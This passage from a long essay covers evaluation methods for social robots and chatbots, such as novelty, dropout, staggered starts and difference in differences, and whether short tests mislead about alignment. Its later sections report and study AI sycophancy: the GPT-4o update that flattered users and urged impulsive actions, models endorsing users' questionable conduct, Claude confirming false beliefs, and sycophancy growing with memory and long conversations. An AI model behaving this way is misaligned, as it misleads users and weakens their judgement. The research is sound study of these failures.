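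The more engaging version did not serve its practical goal detectably better in any of these experiments, and in two it did worse. In the clearest case, people talked less to the counsellor with fixed behaviour but walked an estimated 848 more steps a day with it than with the varied one. Their pedometers stored up to six weeks of steps, so skipping a conversation did not erase that day's count. However, steps fell faster with the fixed version, so its advantage was shrinking, and 848 may be closer to the gap at the start than to the average gap.

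Bickmore, Schulman and Yin offer three explanations. Hearing the same praise every day may help form a habit, frequent conversations may make each one less effective, or people may take an entertaining counsellor less seriously. *Active Assistance Technology for Health-Related Behavior Change*, a review of such systems, also describes variety and stories as good for engagement but bad for behaviour. The two experiments are not fully independent, because they used the same counsellor and drew on the same pool of volunteers. They give researchers a reason to measure both engagement and behaviour, but they don't justify making health agents less entertaining.

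A small calculation shows how the two results can part:

total benefit = number of conversations × benefit per conversation

Suppose, as an invented example, that stories raise the number of conversations by 20% but reduce the benefit of each by 25%. The total benefit would fall by 10% (1.2 × 0.75 = 0.9), but a usage log would record only the 20% increase.

### Is longer use a benefit?

One objection to all these remedies is that keeping people interested is not a benefit in itself. Meng and colleagues' trial suggests that an agent takes time people could spend on something else. Some people also keep using one out of guilt. A good exercise coach might be designed so that people eventually stop needing it.

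Bickmore, Schulman and Yin reply that an agent can have no further effect on someone who has stopped using it. *Using Relational Agents to Promote Exercise and Sun Protection* similarly attributes the small effects of computer-based health programmes in general to the many people who hardly engage with them. It also cites trials on depression and on taking medication in which relationship-building agents did improve results, so the failures in the table are not universal.

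The reply is strongest when a benefit depends on continued use. Most people who lose weight regain it after treatment ends, so a tool they abandon after a month is of little use. The reply is weaker for skills people can keep, such as reading. Exercise seems closer to weight loss. Two weeks after Laura was removed, 63% of the participants who had completed the study were no more active than before it began. But activity also dropped in the group that had never had Laura, so the end of daily record-keeping may have mattered as much as the loss of Laura.

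Even where continued use is necessary to reach an agent's goal, it may not be enough. To find out, researchers need to measure progress towards that goal in everyone assigned to the agent, including those who stopped using it. Velicer, Redding and colleagues planned such a comparison in *Using relational agents to increase engagement in computer-based interventions*. They recruited 1,639 Americans at risk from too little exercise and too much sun, and compared a control group, a tailored computer programme and a relationship-building agent, with measurements at the start and after 12 and 24 months.

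## Separating novelty from dropout, learning and product updates

Measurements a year apart, like those Velicer and colleagues planned, can show whether a benefit lasts, but not why it grew or shrank in between. Interest may have faded, people may have learned to use the agent, the unhappiest participants may have dropped out, or the maker may have changed the software. A single curve of average scores can't distinguish these explanations, as a simple equation shows.

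### A lasting level, novelty and learning

Suppose that a person's response to an agent, such as a rating from 0 to 100, has three parts:

R(t) = L + N × e^(−t/n) + G × (1 − e^(−t/g))

R(t) is the response *t* days after first use. L is the lasting level, or what the person would think of the agent with no novelty and no practice. N is the size of the novelty effect at first use, and it is negative for someone who feels uneasy around a new robot. The number e is about 2.718. The novelty effect takes *n* days to shrink to about 37% of its starting size. G is the most that learning can add, and a person takes *g* days to gain about 63% of it. In the long run, the response settles at L + G.

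The numbers in this example are invented. Both agents have a lasting level of 50, *n* = 7 days and *g* = 14 days. Agent A is exciting but simple (N = 30, G = 5). Agent B is dull at first but rewards practice (N = 5, G = 25). Each cell is the sum of the lasting level, novelty and learning.

| Day | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 + 26.0 + 0.3 ≈ 76 | 50 + 4.3 + 1.7 ≈ 56 |
| 7 | 50 + 11.0 + 2.0 ≈ 63 | 50 + 1.8 + 9.8 ≈ 62 |
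| 30 | 50 + 0.4 + 4.4 ≈ 55 | 50 + 0.1 + 22.1 ≈ 72 |

A test on day 1 puts agent A ahead by 20 points, and a test on day 30 puts agent B ahead by 17. B overtakes A between day 7 and day 8. Both tests correctly measure people's opinions at the time, so a more careful questionnaire on day 1 would still have put A ahead.

Following one group for longer doesn't always reveal the parts either. If novelty fades as fast as learning grows (*n* = *g*), the equation simplifies to:

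R(t) = (L + G) + (N − G) × e^(−t/n)

The ratings now depend only on the difference between the novelty effect (N) and the gain from learning (G). A fall from 80 to 60 could come from a novelty effect of 20 and no learning, or from a novelty effect of 30 and a learning gain of 10. If N and G are equal, people give the same rating every day even if a strong novelty effect is fading.

The exponential shape is an assumption too. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) draws on daily results from thousands of product tests, in which some effects faded gradually and others dropped sharply and then levelled off. It models the gradual kind with terms such as 1/t^0.35 and the sharp kind with terms such as 1/t². By day 30, 1/t^0.35 is still at 30% of its day-1 value, while agent A's novelty effect is below 2%. If the true decay were this gradual, a researcher who assumed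 it was exponential would mistake much of the remaining novelty for part of the lasting level.

### When the least satisfied people leave

Averages can also change when no individual does. Suppose 100 people try an agent, and 50 rate it 80 while 50 rate it 40, so the mean is 60. Then 30 of the low raters leave, and everyone else gives the same rating as before:

(50 × 80 + 20 × 40) / 70 = 68.6

The mean has risen by 8.6 points though nobody changed their mind.

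Dropout could explain the later rise in Karotz ratings but not the earlier fall, because the average goes up when unhappy owners leave. To check, researchers can recalculate the earlier averages using only the people who stayed to the end. In the example, those 70 people averaged 68.6 from the start, so the apparent rise disappears. If the Karotz owners who stayed rated the robot higher at the end than they had during the dip, at least part of the recovery was real.

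That check applies only to the people who stayed. The 30 who left might have changed their minds afterwards. If their ratings could be anything from 0 to 100, the mean for all 100 people could be between 48 and 78. Few published averages include a range like this, although it is easy to calculate.

Usage logs have the same problem when researchers sort people by how many days they have used a product. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, a paper on Microsoft's product tests, point out that people with five days of use are probably the most loyal. A trend from day 1 to day 5 may therefore reflect which people kept using the product. Researchers can restrict the analysis to people with at least five days of use, but those people don't represent all users. Even that restriction is rarely possible in public places, because most studies there pool encounters with different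 people, as *RoboCafé in the Open* notes.

Dropout can also make a harmful change look harmless. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, consider a streaming service that adds advertisements between programmes. People click on them at first and then learn to ignore them, while some get annoyed and leave. To include the leavers, the researchers compare the total value of each version:

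total value = sum over all future days of (average clicks per active user × share of users still active)

They tested the method by adding artificial effects to 14 days of click data from 41,768 users. Over 100 simulations, the advertisements raised clicks by an average of 0.32 in the first week and had almost no long-term effect among active users (0.02), but they lowered the total value by 0.70. The researchers built the users' departures into the simulations, so the result shows only that such a case is possible. For a companion chatbot, the equivalent mistake would be to report steady weekly conversation among current users after half of the original users had left.

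### Updates, seasons and the study itself

If a company updates its chatbot in the third week of a study, everyone who started together gets the new version after the same amount of use, so any effect of the update will look like an effect of three weeks' use. Seasons cause the same confusion, as when the reading robot's summer trial ran into families' holidays. According to *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments*, tests that begin on a weekend can also show a trend very like a novelty effect, so Microsoft's researchers usually compare whole weeks.

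People who know that someone is watching may also behave well at first. In *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior* (2025), a robot tried to get people to stand up and move during breaks. In the second session, fewer participants stood up immediately and fewer stayed active throughout the break. According to the paper, participants may have lost their curiosity once they realised that the robot would not respond to what they did, or they may have felt less obliged to be polite to a robot they already knew.

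The first explanation combines novelty with learning. Researchers could test it with a robot that comments on whether people have stood up. If the lack of feedback caused the decline, these comments should slow it. To test whether people complied out of politeness, researchers could tell some participants that nobody would check their behaviour, which should lower compliance from the first session if politeness played a part.

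Repeated questionnaires may also change people's answers. In *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier Pepper study with people who care for an ill or disabled relative or friend. Each conversation with the robot was meant to last five to ten minutes, followed by ten to 15 minutes of questionnaires about the caregivers' feelings. Their loneliness fell by about 0.05 points per session on a seven-point scale, but the study had no group that only filled in the questionnaires. In the week-long chatbot experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, loneliness also fell among people who only answered surveys.

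The caregivers' answers and the recordings also differed in how much change they showed. By the study's fitted trends, caregivers' ratings of how much they had disclosed rose by roughly a seventh over the ten sessions, from about 3.2 to 3.7 out of seven, while the average length of a spoken answer more than doubled, from about 20 seconds to 45. The Cozmo study had a similar mismatch between children's reports and the robot's logs. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers need not be more personal, so the recordings are not necessarily the better measure.

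Confusion can also look like interest in usage logs. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a test on Microsoft's news homepage in which a button that opened the company's Mail app replaced one that led to Outlook.com. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, clicks on the one beside it by 27% and clicks on the whole page by 4.7%, but the increase on the button shrank quickly from day to day. The team believes people kept pressing it hoping to reach Outlook, tried the button beside it and eventually gave up. The team stopped the test early to avoid annoying more users. People could similarly give more commands for a while if a voice assistant became worse at understanding them.

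### Comparing newcomers and long-term users on the same day

Researchers can control for product updates and seasons by staggering when people start. They randomly assign participants to groups that receive the agent in different weeks. In the fourth week, for example, they can compare people who have had it since the first week with people who have just received it. Both groups are using the same software at the same time of year, so a difference between them should come from how long they have used it.

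Google uses a version of this design at large scale. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied whether people learn to ignore search advertisements. Companies usually compare a current version, A, with a new version, B, by showing each to a random group of users. Running such a test for months was not enough, because seasons and changes to the search system could outweigh the slow change in users' habits. The team found it practically impossible to correct for these effects statistically, so they changed the experiment.

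One group of users saw version B every day for months. Each day, the team also showed version B, for that day only, to a fresh random group from a large pool of people who normally saw version A. They compared how often the two groups clicked on advertisements that day. Both groups were seeing the same thing, so the team could attribute the difference to what each group had seen before. In a simpler design, researchers wait until the test is over, give both groups the same version and look for remaining differences. Unlike a withdrawal study, this leaves everyone with a product, but it produces no results until the end.

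After each of ten changes to Google's advertising system, users' willingness to click moved towards a new steady level along a roughly exponential curve. The change depended on the quality of the advertisements they had seen. Google later cut advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that both users and the business benefited. A short test could have favoured more advertisements, because people would not yet have learned to ignore them.

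The comparison assumes that the two groups differ only in their past exposure. Google identifies people by cookies, small files in the browser, so anyone who deletes theirs can end up in the wrong group. The comparison also assumes that one day of version B barely changes people. This is reasonable for a page of search results but less so for a companion chatbot, since a person may remember one intimate conversation for weeks. A social agent study would do better to recruit new people for each start date than to keep drawing from the same pool.

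Sadeghi and colleagues avoid the extra groups by using a method called difference in differences. They take the change over time among people with the new version and subtract the change among people with the old one:

effect of longer use = (new version later − new version at start) − (old version later − old version at start)

The table applies both methods to invented figures for daily requests to a voice assistant. In both rows, longer use lowers daily requests by three and a holiday lowers them by two. In the second row, a bad update to the new version lowers them by another two.

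| What happened | New version, weeks 1 and 4 | New starters, week 4 | Old version, weeks 1 and 4 | Staggered starts | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday | 20, 15 | 18 | 10, 8 | 15 − 18 = −3 | −5 − (−2) = −3 |
| Holiday and bad update | 20, 13 | 16 | 10, 8 | 13 − 16 = −3 | −7 − (−2) = −5 |

Difference in differences assumes that outside events change both versions' figures by the same amount. The holiday meets that condition but the update does not, so the method wrongly counts all of the extra fall as an effect of longer use. Sadeghi and colleagues think seasons rarely cause large errors in practice. Updates are probably a bigger threat than seasons in chatbot studies.

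Staggered starts give the right answer in both rows because the update lowers requests equally among new and long-term users. Real long-term users may mind an update more than new users do, as they probably did when Replika changed. The estimated effect of longer use would then include some of their disappointment.

Neither method separates novelty from learning. Both estimate the combined change in the last two terms of the equation for R(t), so a negative result means only that novelty faded by more than learning added. The estimate can also change for reasons unrelated to either. In another Microsoft test, an app showed some users a special page about its latest changes, and they viewed the regular page 5% less than other users in the first three days. By the third week the gap had shrunk to about 1%, which could be chance. The paper attributes the change to users' learning, but the special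 page appeared only on the first launch after the update, so the gap would have shrunk even if nobody had got used to anything.

To separate novelty from learning, researchers can measure learning directly, for example by counting how many of a person's requests succeed. They can also give some experienced users a version with a new voice or appearance. If those users respond more strongly for a while, although they know no more about the agent than before, novelty is the likely reason.

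Staggered starts also need many participants. Sadeghi and colleagues derive the statistical variance of each estimate, where *n* is now the number of participants, *k* the number of groups, σ² the variance of individual scores and ρ the correlation between one person's scores at two times:

staggered starts: 2*k*σ² / *n*

difference in differences: 8(1 − ρ)σ² / *n*

With 40 participants, five groups and a correlation of 0.5, the margin of error is about 0.98 standard deviations for staggered starts and 0.62 for difference in differences. A robot study of that size might detect only the largest changes with either method. Comparing more than one pair of groups can reduce the error. Simionato and colleagues combine all available pairs and give more weight to the more precise ones. This halved the width of their confidence intervals compared with Google's method.

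### Keeping everyone in the analysis

Some of the remaining confounds are the passage of time and the effect of answering the study's questions. To measure these, researchers can randomly assign people to either one session with the agent or many, and question everyone on the same dates. At the end, both groups have one more session. If people who have met the agent only once before rate that session the same as those who have met it 20 times, repeated contact probably did not change the ratings. The comparison assumes that the first session has little effect weeks later. Kirk and colleagues included a single-conversation group but did not randomly assign people to it.

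Analysing everyone assigned means comparing the groups as randomized, including people who stopped using the agent. Researchers first have to distinguish people who stop using it from people who stop answering. Someone who abandons a chatbot after three days can still fill in a loneliness questionnaire a month later, and those answers belong in the chatbot group's average. That person's minutes of use after quitting count as zero, but a missing rating can't be counted as zero because that would invent an opinion.

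In Guingrich and Graziano's Replika trial, 28 of the 183 participants dropped out, 12 from the chatbot group and 16 from the group that played word games. The researchers had announced in advance that they would analyse only the 155 who finished, so they did not choose this approach to suit the results. The similar dropout in the two groups is reassuring, but different sorts of people could still have left each one. Sixteen of the 28 dropouts had answered the first weekly survey, and an analysis of all 183 participants could have used those answers.

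When answers are missing, researchers can model who leaves. One common method gives extra weight to people who stayed but resemble those who left. In the earlier example, all 50 high raters stayed but only 20 of the 50 low raters did, a rate of 40%. Each remaining low rater therefore counts as 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 people:

(50 × 80 + 20 × 2.5 × 40) / 100 = 60

The weighted mean is back at 60, which is correct if the low raters who left would now give the same ratings, on average, as the low raters who stayed. If they left because something went badly wrong after their last survey, the weighted mean is too high, and there would be no way to tell from the data. Asking people who leave for their reasons and a final rating takes less work than any model and needs fewer assumptions.

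### How long studies last in practice

These remedies take time, and many studies are short. In their review, Matheus and colleagues count a study as long-term after as few as four sessions, so a study could qualify within a week, though many lasted longer. In the invented example, agent A is still about 12 points ahead on day 3, so researchers who stopped then would choose the agent that people later like less. Matheus and colleagues also found few studies of teenagers or workplaces, which makes it harder to say whether novelty fades at the same speed for everyone.

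Whether a study counts as long-term can depend on whether one counts sessions or weeks. In *How Does Delegation in Social Interaction Evolve Over Time?*, blind participants used a navigation robot in three sessions over three weeks. The study falls one session short of the review's minimum, although it lasted longer than some studies that would qualify. The paper calls the right length for such studies an open question that depends on the context.

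In a follow-up reported in *Will People Enjoy a Robot Trainer?* (2026), one 26-year-old man ran with a pace-setting robot for five sessions of 20 to 25 minutes. His rating of how much fun it was slipped after the first session, while his ratings of helpfulness and trust stayed fairly steady. The researchers call this a promising sign that people's good opinion of the robot is not only due to novelty. This justifies a larger study, but one runner's ratings can't establish how others would respond.

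Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that dropout, selection and spurious trends can affect the results of long tests more than the product does. Researchers who extend a study from one month to six without tracking who drops out may therefore get a less trustworthy average.

The caregivers' ten sessions with Pepper took place over five weeks, which Laban and colleagues describe as relatively long for research on robots. Ratings of the robot's warmth and competence rose throughout, but the researchers could not tell whether the novelty had ended. They write that five weeks may have been too short to see interest decline, and that the field has no standard measure of when novelty is over.

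They still think novelty is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised the ratings immediately, not gradually. This is a good argument against excitement as the cause of the rise. But a positive novelty effect could have been fading while learning or rapport raised the ratings by more than the fading lowered them. The ratings could also have risen because caregivers who felt awkward talking to a robot in the first session had relaxed by the fifth, which would be a negative novelty effect wearing off.

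Laban and colleagues did not use a control group, partly because caregivers are hard to recruit, and say that each person served as their own control. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences such as age, but not the effects of practice, the season or answering the same questions ten times. Of the 40 recruits, two never took part and four dropped out, mainly because of their caring duties, so the caregivers under the most strain may be missing from the results. If half of the caregivers had started three weeks later and filled in the same questionnaires while they waited, the researchers could have compared newcomers with experienced participants on the same dates, without recruiting anyone else.

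## Whether short evaluations of helpfulness and alignment mislead

Laban and colleagues warned that five weeks may be too short to see people lose interest in a robot. Chatbot companies often choose between versions using shorter evaluations, in which they score answers to fixed questions, ask people to rate single replies and try a new version on a small share of users. If people's responses change over the following months, a company may release the worse version or train a model to do things its users later regret.

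Alignment here means how well an assistant serves the user's considered interests, meaning what the user would want after thinking it over and learning the consequences. These can differ from what the user wants when asking. For example, someone who has shouted at their sister may want a chatbot to say the shouting was justified, but also want to stay on good terms with her. Helpfulness is similarly ambiguous, because an answer can seem helpful to the user without helping.

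### How companies judge assistants

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that a new version of ChatGPT went through at the time. Other developers use similar methods.

| Method | What it measures | Time span |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | How well the model answers a set list of prompts | One answer or a short scripted exchange |
| Expert spot check | What experienced testers think after talking to the model | A few conversations |
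| Ratings and comparisons | Which answer people prefer, or whether they press thumbs up | Usually one answer or one conversation |
| Live comparison (A/B test) | Ratings and use in two groups of real users with different versions | As long as the test runs, often days or weeks |

Safety tests are also short. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* that most evaluate single responses to researcher-written prompts. Some tests have several turns, but they usually cover users who are trying to misuse the model, not those who talk to it every evening.

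Preference training builds quick judgements into the model itself. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and researchers train a second model, called a preference model, to predict their choices. The preference model gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version:

probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = σ( *r*(A) − *r*(B) )

As in the steering method, σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If A scores one point more than B, about 73% of people should prefer A. The company then trains the assistant to write answers that score higher. This procedure ignores what happens to people afterwards, so an answer they like now but regret in a week can score as high as one they still value.

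Besides human ratings, companies now train models on examples that models write to fit a set of principles. But human feedback is still central, and most of it records what people preferred when they gave it.

### The strong claim, outcome by outcome

The strong claim is that short tests are systematically wrong, meaning their errors run in a predictable direction and don't shrink with more participants. Kirk and colleagues make a version of this claim, concluding that the short-term preferences typically used in training overestimate how much people will approve of relationship-seeking behaviour in the long run. Their conclusion covers one kind of behaviour and mainly one outcome, appeal. The table compares the strong claim against five outcomes.

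| Outcome | Short test compared with the later result | Main evidence | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal | Overstates it for warm chatbots and some toys, understates it for cold chatbots | Warm versions' lead fell from 11 points to 4 in the trial by Kirk and colleagues; under a third of children used Cozmo consistently for eight weeks | Firm for chatbot warmth, weaker for robots |
| Perceived helpfulness | Matches for warm against cold chatbots, overstates it for personal conversations | The same chatbot trial | Fairly firm, but one trial |
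| Reliance and attachment | Understates them or cannot see them | Reliance grew over a month of personal conversations | Moderate |
| Well-being | Overstates lasting benefit from friendly chat | People felt better after a chat, but trials found no detectable lasting gain | Moderate, and weak for apps with a specific purpose |
| Beliefs about the agent | Roughly matches after the first session | Children's view of Cozmo and adults' placing of a chatbot between tool and friend changed early and mostly held | Moderate |

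The best evidence on reliance comes from comparing people assigned to discuss different topics. Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wanted to discuss problems with the model between sessions, acted on its advice or used information it gave. People assigned to personal conversations scored 7.2 points higher than those assigned to policy conversations in the first week and 10.1 points higher in the fourth. The gap in how comfortable they felt disclosing things about themselves grew from 4.2 points to 9.3.

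These figures are more convincing than the growing sadness at the end of each week, much of which appeared as the trial was ending. Both topic groups were about to lose the model, so the approaching end can't easily explain why their results diverged. People came to rely more on personal conversations even as the helpfulness ratings for those conversations fell relative to those for policy conversations. A single-session test could not have shown this, because there is no time between sessions to ask about.

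Short tests of well-being often measure mood just after a chat instead of lasting loneliness, and repeating them for a year would still not measure loneliness. The same problem arises when a study measures how calm a child is with a robot but aims to improve how the child interacts with people, as in the Qrobot trial by Meng and colleagues.

The strong claim that short evaluations mislead therefore goes too far. Short tests err in different directions for different outcomes, and they are fairly accurate for two of the five. They seem to favour agents that are pleasant from the start, and they are poorly suited to detecting reliance. How much harm this does depends on how companies use the results.

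### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's written instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

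The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new ways to use feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as an extra reward in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because it sometimes favours agreeable answers.

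A modest change in weights can do this. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main signal and user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| 60% and 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training would favour honesty in the first row and flattery in the second, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

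The fixed evaluations found no serious problems, and the small group of users in the live comparison seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but they did not measure it before release. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

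OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. This is only part of the explanation. The company recognised the problem within about two days of completing the release, so a one-day test that measured sycophancy would probably have caught it. The main fault was that the tests measured approval, and a longer test of approval might have missed the problem too.

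Users had the ChatGPT update for less than a week, so nobody knows whether those who liked it would have tired of it. The number of users may have mattered more than the number of days in exposing the update's problems. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the full release would have produced many disturbing conversations of a kind that might rarely occur in a small trial.

### People prefer advice that agrees with them

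Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how much people like agreeable advice and how it affects their judgement. They first gave 11 language models 11,587 requests for advice and descriptions of questionable conduct. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The set included 2,000 posts from people who had asked a Reddit forum whether they had behaved badly and been told by readers that they were in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases.

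In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 people in the United States each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set the chatbot either to endorse what the person had done or to disapprove of it. People with the endorsing version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Yet they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality and their own likelihood of returning 13% higher.

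Another of the experiments separated agreement from friendliness, which the warm chatbots in the trial by Kirk and colleagues combined. Participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply that agreed or disagreed with them in a warm or machine-like style. Agreement changed how right they felt and how willing they were to make amends, but style had no detectable effect on either. If this holds for longer use, making a chatbot colder would not remove the harm to people's judgement.

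The size of the effect is uncertain because no group talked to a neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so they compared endorsement with disapproval. The disapproving version may therefore account for part of the half-point difference by making people more willing to apologise. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so they could not see whether anyone made up with the other person a week later.

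Still, a short test can again reveal the problem if it measures more than satisfaction, because people's high ratings and their reduced willingness to apologise appeared in the same session. A company that measured only quality and willingness to return would choose the flattering version, but it would have reason to hesitate if it also asked about the conflict.

### How users rated conversations that could mislead them

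Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar problems in real use. They used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The models checked for three risks: that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs, that the user was handing moral judgements over to Claude, or that Claude was making the user's important personal decisions. The researchers call this disempowerment "potential" because a transcript rarely shows what the user values or what happened afterwards.

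In a severe case, Claude might confirm a user's delusion that the government was plotting against them, or write all of a user's romantic messages, which the user then sent unchanged. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about one in 1,300 conversations for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for moral judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for at least one of these problems, compared with less than 1% of those on software. A benchmark made mostly of coding questions would therefore be a poor measure of this risk.

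The researchers also examined more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three risks, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's moral judgement or sent the message it wrote, but it remained above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs.

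The study cannot show that users approved at first and regretted it later, although the ratings fit that pattern, because it did not follow the same people over time. The high and low ratings come from different conversations. Ratings were low among users who showed signs of having acted partly by definition, since many of those signs were themselves expressions of regret, such as users writing that they should have trusted their own intuition. The researchers could also detect regret only if the user came back to the same conversation and mentioned it.

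The exception for false beliefs matters more for evaluation, because people who don't know that a chatbot has misled them have no reason to rate it lower, even after a year. Collecting user ratings for longer would not reveal this kind of harm, so evaluators have to check whether users' beliefs are true.

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether training on preferences would make disempowering answers more common. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such answers, collected 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, to pick the best. The share of disempowering answers among its picks changed little as it chose from larger sets. So preference training need not make such answers more common, even when users approve of them, but this preference model did little to reduce them either. The result is rough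 because the software that labelled the answers sometimes labelled similar ones differently.

### Has the user changed or the model?

A chatbot that served someone well in January may serve them badly in June for two reasons. The person may have come to trust it more or check it less, or the model may behave differently because it now has a long record of what that person thinks. Ratings collected over months combine the effects of both changes.

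*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) isolated the second reason. Thirty-eight American college students used a chatbot for whatever they liked for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. The researchers then gave several models the same requests for personal advice, with and without a student's chat history, and measured how often the advice was overly agreeable. No user took part in this step, so any difference had to come from the model.

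A short profile of the user, like those commercial chatbots store as memory, increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout the profile made no significant difference, but the full conversation history raised agreement by 25%. An artificial conversation that belonged to no participant still raised it by 15%, so some of the increase may come from the length of the conversation rather than knowledge of the person. Growing sycophancy is common but avoidable, since GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the profile or the history.

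The same team also checked whether models slanted their explanations of politics towards the user's views. The models did so only when they could infer those views correctly. A test that begins with a blank conversation would miss this, because the model has nothing to infer from.

Researchers can measure these changes without waiting months by giving the model a prewritten history. *PersistBench* (2026) pairs a neutral question with stored memories that contain extreme or plainly false opinions, flattering self-descriptions or claims of expertise, and checks whether the model panders to them. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant correctly chooses whether to use, ignore, limit or update a memory. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) covers self-modifying personal assistants, where one agreeable response could influence many later ones.

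Long conversations can also weaken a model's safeguards. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's protections worked more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. Anthropic says its safeguards mostly operate on individual exchanges and may miss a pattern that builds up over many. In the Claude study, most groups of conversations that risked creating false beliefs got worse as they went on, with the user adding to a theory and Claude confirming each addition. Conversations in which users handed moral judgements or decisions to Claude were more often stable.

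Not every trend can be explained by a long history of use or by a single new model. Among the conversations that Claude users rated, moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June. People talked more about high-risk topics, which explains part of the increase, but the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp rise, but a change of model alone would not produce an increase that continued for months. Users may have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings, and the data can't separate these explanations.

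An experiment could separate the user's part from the model's. Researchers would take long-term users, switch off the chatbot's memory for a random half, and compare both halves with new users:

total change = (long-term users with memory − long-term users without) + (long-term users without memory − new users)

Suppose that long-term users follow the chatbot's advice 60% of the time with its memory on and 50% with it off, while new users follow it 30% of the time. If the new users are otherwise similar, the model's memory accounts for 10 points of the 30-point difference, and changes in the users account for the other 20. The test would have to be brief, because people who notice that a chatbot has forgotten them may stop following its advice out of annoyance.

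### When a short test is enough

Many useful judgements don't depend on how long an evaluation lasts, such as whether a program runs or a dose of medicine is correct. Ibrahim and colleagues, who argue for longer evaluations, accept that fixed tests work well for harmful content such as toxic or illegal material. Cheng and colleagues showed from single answers alone that a wide range of models were sycophantic.

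Short tests can also rank two agents correctly but get the size of the difference wrong, as with the warm and cold chatbots. The earlier equation treats a person's response as the sum of a lasting level, novelty and learning. If two versions are equally exciting at first and equally easy to learn, subtracting one version's rating from the other's cancels the novelty and learning terms and leaves the difference in lasting level. That difference is the same every day, so a short test also gets its size right.

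Two versions of a chatbot probably meet this condition if they differ only in how often they get sums right, but they may not if they differ in warmth, humour or memory. When they don't, a short test can even rank them in the wrong order, as it would have when comparing how engaging personal and policy conversations were.

Slow studies also have drawbacks. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, or roughly one every ten weeks. With time for recruitment and analysis, a four-week trial could easily finish after the company had replaced the version it tested. Holding updates back for such trials would also delay real improvements for users.

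Money is a smaller obstacle for a large company. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid, 2,000 people talking to a chatbot for ten minutes on 20 days would cost about £80,000, plus pay for the time they spend on questionnaires. The result remains useful for longer if the trial varies a behaviour, such as warmth, instead of comparing two products, because the next model will also have some level of warmth.

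### Why returning users are not proof

Instead of using questionnaires, companies could check who still uses the product after six months. This measures what people do over a long period, but people may return to something that does not serve them, as the participants who expected to go back to the flattering chatbot might have done.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan analysed this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), a theoretical paper about online platforms. In their model, users have inconsistent preferences because an impulsive process responds to whatever comes next, while a more deliberate one weighs long-term value. People may stay longer because they value the content more or because they find it harder to stop. A platform that sees only usage can't easily tell which, and maximising usage can make its users worse off.

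Suppose, as a simplification, that after each message a person goes on to another on impulse with probability *p*, and otherwise stops. The average number of messages is then 1 / (1 − *p*). Suppose also that the person, on reflection, values the first message at 6 points, and that each further message wastes time worth half a point.

| Pull of the next message (*p*) | Average messages | Considered value |
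|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5 | 6 − 4 × 0.5 = 4 |
| 0.90 | 10 | 6 − 9 × 0.5 = 1.5 |
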